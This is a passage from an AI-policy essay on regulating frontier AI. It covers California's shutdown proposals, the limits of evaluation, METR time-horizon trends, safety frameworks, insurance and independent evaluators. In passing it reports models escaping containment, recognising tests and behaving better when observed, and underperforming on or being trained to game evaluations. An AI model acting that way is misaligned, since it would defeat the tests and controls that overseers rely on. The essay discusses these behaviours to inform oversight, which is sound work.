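The escapes also suggest that containment, an important safety measure, is not yet reliable. Developers test models in closed environments so that a dangerous action will do no harm. The record of these environments looks a little like that of the first antilock brakes on trucks, though nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate for AI containment.

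California's November recommendations would require companies to develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models. This might work as technology-forcing, because developers control their own computers and can presumably switch them off. A shutdown order would be much less effective against a model whose weights anyone can download or one that has copied itself elsewhere.

The state is also short of people to verify such measures. Moses describes two laws that California passed in 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

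### Waiting or acting

People have drawn opposite conclusions from AI being both unsettled and very widely used, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has been on both sides. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. In his veto message, he described AI as still in its infancy and stressed the need for adaptable rules, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

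In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations he announced two months later include compulsory outside oversight and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These measures go further in some respects than the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Newsom said that California "isn't waiting until it is too late."

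AI had not matured much in those two years. New models were still replacing old ones within months, and formal standards were still missing. Newsom's office justified the new recommendations by citing the recent escapes and companies' efforts to automate AI research. His change of position makes sense if evidence of danger matters more than maturity, but it also means the traditional signals contributed little to the decision.

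Gervais argued in 2010 that regulators should generally wait, because rules for an unformed technology usually miss their target. AI shows most of his signs of an unformed technology, since nobody can confidently predict its uses or its leading companies. The EU's experience also supports him, because the AI Act would have been out of date almost immediately if it had passed as the Commission first wrote it. But Gervais made an exception for grave harms, and the incidents of 2026 make it harder to call such harms speculative. Those incidents also weaken Koh and Sanguanmoo's view that the 2023 call for a pause was premature.

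Wide use strengthens the case for acting. A fault in a popular model can affect millions of people before anyone corrects it, and businesses that build on AI will resist changes that disrupt them. Asoni and colleagues note that competition regulators began examining generative AI much earlier than they had other industries, probably because they had failed to stop a few companies from dominating search and social media.

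Singer and colleagues call the choice between acting early and acting late an "evidence dilemma". They favour laws such as SB 53 that make companies produce evidence for later rules, and report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so some readers may discount its trust in companies to design their own safeguards. Its argument for collecting evidence first is still persuasive for duties that impose little burden. It is weaker for shutdown powers, because a government that waits for an emergency to show it needs such a power won't have it in time.

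California's proposals require very different levels of technological maturity. A duty to report incidents or prepare for a shutdown can apply to almost any model, whatever its design. Compulsory testing requires tests that predict real behaviour, and Zhu's results show how easily familiar benchmarks can mislead. A cap on recursive self-improvement requires a way to tell when a company has gone from using AI as a research tool to letting it run the research. Baseline safety standards would be the most likely to become outdated quickly if they named particular techniques.

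Any of these rules would have to work for models that do not exist yet. Moses notes that California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up or the state uses another fast route. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028. By then, a model released on the day of Newsom's announcement would be less than three months from the age at which developers typically withdraw models.

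## Other indicators and legal triggers for frontier AI

Regulators who can't wait for AI models to stop changing rapidly can use five indicators to judge whether a rule would be workable: how reliable the tests are, how fast capabilities grow compared with the speed of rulemaking, whether developers agree on safety measures, what insurers will cover, and how much outsiders can see inside the companies. All five can improve while the technology is still changing. Developers can influence each indicator, so regulators also need to know how a company might distort it.

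### How far tests can be trusted

A regulator usually wants a test to show that a model can't do something dangerous. Failure at a task easier than the dangerous one is good evidence of this, provided the model was performing as well as it can. If the model succeeds at every task, the test doesn't show where its abilities end.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, so METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model make poor choices on a more open-ended task, and limited information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly in line with earlier trends.

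The next evaluation, of Mythos 5.1, depended even more on the company. METR (2026) relied mainly on answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Harder tests are expensive because people have to attempt them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having people attempt 50 tasks twice, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than $1 million. A government could afford that, but time is the bigger problem. Twenty specialists would need a month, and the tasks might be too easy for AI again within a year.

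Evaluators also have to judge how a model tends to behave, and their methods for this are weaker. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator can't rely on this reassurance for long, because it will no longer hold as models become more capable.

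Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

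Current tests are therefore much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. They can support a duty to test and publish the results, or a rule that stops a company from releasing a model that fails, but not yet a rule that treats a pass as proof of safety. A company could also game such a rule by training the model on similar tasks, or by giving testers a version that performs below its best. To limit this, a regulator could keep some tests secret and insist on testing the strongest version.

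### Pace against rulemaking time

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the same task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

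If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to some rulemaking periods. The last column uses the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From METR's November 2026 update to January 2028, when a California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect | 13.4 | 3.7 | 13-fold | 4-fold |
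| A two-year rulemaking | 24 | 6.7 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 | 11.1 | 2,200-fold | 50-fold |
| The FAA's estimate for passenger-spaceflight rules | 60 | 16.7 | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

By January 2028, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The larger figures only extend the trend and are not forecasts, since no one knows how long it will last. But even at the slower rate, the tasks that models can do would change several times while a legislature debated a bill.

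The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Small errors in the doubling time still compound. If the true value is within 10% of 3.6 months, growth over two years could be anywhere from about 70-fold to 170-fold.

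The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added and revised tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for the models.

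The most serious objection is that these tasks don't resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. A regulator could allow for a fixed delay of that size, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

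Some of this gap probably comes from how companies train their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Judgement is harder to train. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR did rate newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

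Legislatures can't tell from the pace of AI progress which danger to regulate, but the pace does limit how they can write the law. A list of dangerous capabilities written into a statute would probably be out of date before it took effect, so the statute should set the duty and let an agency revise the list. Even if the agency revised it every year, time horizons could grow tenfold between revisions. Companies can also game the measurement of time horizons by training on similar tasks or keeping their best models private. METR's November figures cover only public models.

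### Whether developers agree on safety measures

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which identifies dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards the developer will apply if a model reaches those thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds. If the frameworks came to specify the same tests, thresholds and safeguards, they would be nearly as useful to a regulator as a consensus standard.

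AI companies' safety frameworks are not yet ready to become binding rules. Many cover the same broad dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks the field still lacks a shared understanding of the current risk and of how well existing precautions work. If so, a government that made today's frameworks binding would mostly be enforcing each company's own choices.

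Companies can also rewrite those choices. Anthropic's August report revised its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that the third version of the company's framework dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable while knowledge is poor, but companies could copy each other's weakest promises, so a regulator should check whether frameworks are converging on stricter or looser terms.

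Even an agreed threshold needs an agreed way to calculate the number. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR later estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

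Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of research. The duty would apply if the law used the top of METR's range, but not if it used the 1.97 figure or the bottom of the range. The legislature would have to choose which figure counts and who calculates it. Using the top of the range would make more sense where failing to notice that the threshold had been crossed could be catastrophic, and it would give companies a reason to produce better measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

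Existing frameworks can therefore support a duty to disclose, preferably in a common format so that outsiders can compare them. They can support a performance-based rule only after developers, evaluators and the regulator can reproduce each other's measurements.

### What insurers will cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance normally makes a company less careful because the insurer pays for part of the damage, an effect called moral hazard. But insurers can inspect companies, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover those that don't take precautions. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh moral hazard.

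Trout sees the greatest potential where the damage could exceed what a company owns. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it owns. A precaution that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save society $250 million a year but the company only $25 million, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

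Now suppose the law requires $300 billion of insurance, priced at the expected claims. The premium would be $300 million a year without the precaution and $150 million with it, so the company would take the precaution. If the insurer couldn't see whether the company had taken it, the premium would be the same either way and the incentive would disappear. No single insurer could pay a claim that large, so a real mandate would have to be much smaller and would correct less of the problem.

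So far, insurers are moving away from these risks. In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of cover on its own. The paper recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others. The mandate would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because no outside party would have money at risk.

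Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the paper. Pricing raises a more basic doubt, because a mutual would cover a few developers with no history of catastrophic claims and would have to base premiums on the same evaluations that METR finds inadequate. A regulator would therefore learn more from what an insurer required of developers than from the fact that they were insured. If several insurers, with their own money at stake, asked for the same containment test, officials would have some reason to require it. Companies could weaken this evidence by buying policies with low limits or choosing insurers that make only superficial checks.

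### What outsiders can see

All of these indicators depend on information that companies hold. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

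In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

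Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't withdraw its supervisor's access, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw an evaluator's. This objection is hard to answer without legislation, but it doesn't make the arrangement useless, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold.

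Governments also need people who can use the access. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that frontier companies increasingly control the expertise that effective governance depends on. Governments do have some expertise of their own. METR, for example, moved its own testing onto open-source software developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A regulator could usefully measure how many of a developer's important safety results its own staff can reproduce. Counting evaluators or meetings would be easier, but a company could raise those numbers while restricting the evidence that matters.

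Regulators can begin developing tests and reporting formats with voluntary access. They need more than voluntary access for licensing and emergency shutdown orders, because a company would have the strongest reason to restrict access when an official was considering whether to stop the company.

### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws already contain triggers, conditions that bring a duty into force when a developer meets them. The most common is the amount of computing used to train a model. A standard approximation is:

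training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

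Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of the chips used. Legal duties can therefore apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

A compute threshold becomes less meaningful as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that needs just over 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's, and would fall below both a year later. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or let a model spend more computing on each answer, which the training total doesn't measure.

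Both laws provide for this. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it based on other facts, such as benchmark results and the number of business users. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's procedure suits a fast-moving technology better, if the Commission has the staff to use it.

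### Laws that postpone duties

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the start date of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on when standards were ready. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late. Duties for uses such as hiring would instead start six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and by December 2027 at the latest. Duties for AI built into regulated products would start twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. In 2026 the Council and the European Parliament both dropped the link to standards and made those latest dates the fixed start dates.

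The link made some sense, because companies can't easily comply with a duty that nobody has explained. But it also gave companies on the standards committees a reason to go slowly, as in commercial spaceflight. The final date meant that a slow committee could have postponed the duties for hiring software by at most 16 months. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to either let unclear duties take effect or delay them again.

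The UK government instead tied legislation to understanding of AI's risks. In February 2024 it said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI once that understanding had matured, but it set no test for maturity. The government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, again without a test or a date. Like the FAA's indicators for spaceflight, these statements left officials free to decide that the technology was or wasn't ready to regulate.

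In the United States, the main timing proposals would restrain the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. At METR's current rate, ten years would be 33 doublings, far too many to extrapolate the trend meaningfully. Narrower proposals remain. In October 2026 Mowshowitz described a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, and he thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A national rule can reasonably replace conflicting state rules, but if a ban on state laws took effect before the federal duties did, it would remove California's reporting and disclosure requirements while the evidence is still thin.

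Legal scholars have also proposed delaying a duty until AI can do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This could spare small companies a rule they can't afford. Anthropic's August report already includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's risk assessment. But cheap paperwork doesn't show that a safety measure works, and a regulator would need another way to check a model's review of its own developer. The trigger suits routine reporting much better than measures against catastrophe, because the duty would start only when compliance became cheap enough, regardless of the risk.

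### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Most of these triggers assume that governments should act when they have enough evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that legislators should base AI policy on credible evidence and also use policy to produce it. They favour more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

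Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because companies hold much of the data and do much of the research, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before. A high standard of proof would then lead governments to neglect unfamiliar harms. Firms can also use demands for more research to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that governments adopt disclosure and oversight rules that help them find out about risks, without waiting for proof of harm.

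The two positions agree on most of the early steps but differ more over what to do while the evidence is missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts from many countries, also calls this the "evidence dilemma" and describes two ways to ease it. Governments or companies can prepare measures that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

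The choice between these depends on whether the warning would arrive in time and whether anyone outside the company would see it. Anthropic's redactions support Casper and colleagues, because informative evidence about AI research existed and outsiders still couldn't examine it. More disclosure would help but wouldn't settle everything, since METR saw the redacted evidence and remained very uncertain. If the first clear evidence might be a disaster, it makes more sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof, although even a careful developer would struggle to meet it with present tests.

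### Matching the rule to the indicators

The table applies the indicators to forms of regulation ranging from disclosure to licensing. It synthesizes the evidence discussed so far, and no legislature or agency has adopted it.

| Form of rule | What it needs for frontier AI | Position in late 2026 | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A trigger that identifies the developers, and a common format | Compute thresholds exist, but companies' claims are hard to compare | Vague claims and broad redactions |
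| Incident reporting | A shared definition, and access to logs that would reveal unreported cases | Laws exist, but outside checks are weak | Classifying serious events as minor |
| Voluntary standards | Frameworks that converge on the same measurements | Agreement on broad dangers, little on methods | Agreeing on the weakest practice |
| Performance-based rules | Tests that predict behaviour in use, and a rule for handling uncertainty | Tests can reveal some dangers but can't rule them out | Training for the test, or underperforming on it |
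| Prescriptive rules | A safeguard that works across models, and quick revision | Containment is not yet reliable, and models change within months | Following the letter after the safeguard stops working |
| Licensing or shutdown orders | Legal access, state experts and authority to act | Access is mostly voluntary and companies can limit it | Withholding evidence, or keeping a model internal |

California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is a performance-based rule, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to set a precise limit on how much AI may speed up research. The state could begin by requiring developers to report the speed-up every quarter, using a common method, and giving its own experts a legal right to inspect the unredacted data. At the same time, it could set a provisional threshold and require a developer to pause further automation if the top of the estimated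 range crossed it. A quarter is slightly shorter than METR's current doubling time, so officials could revise the threshold before the models had changed drastically.
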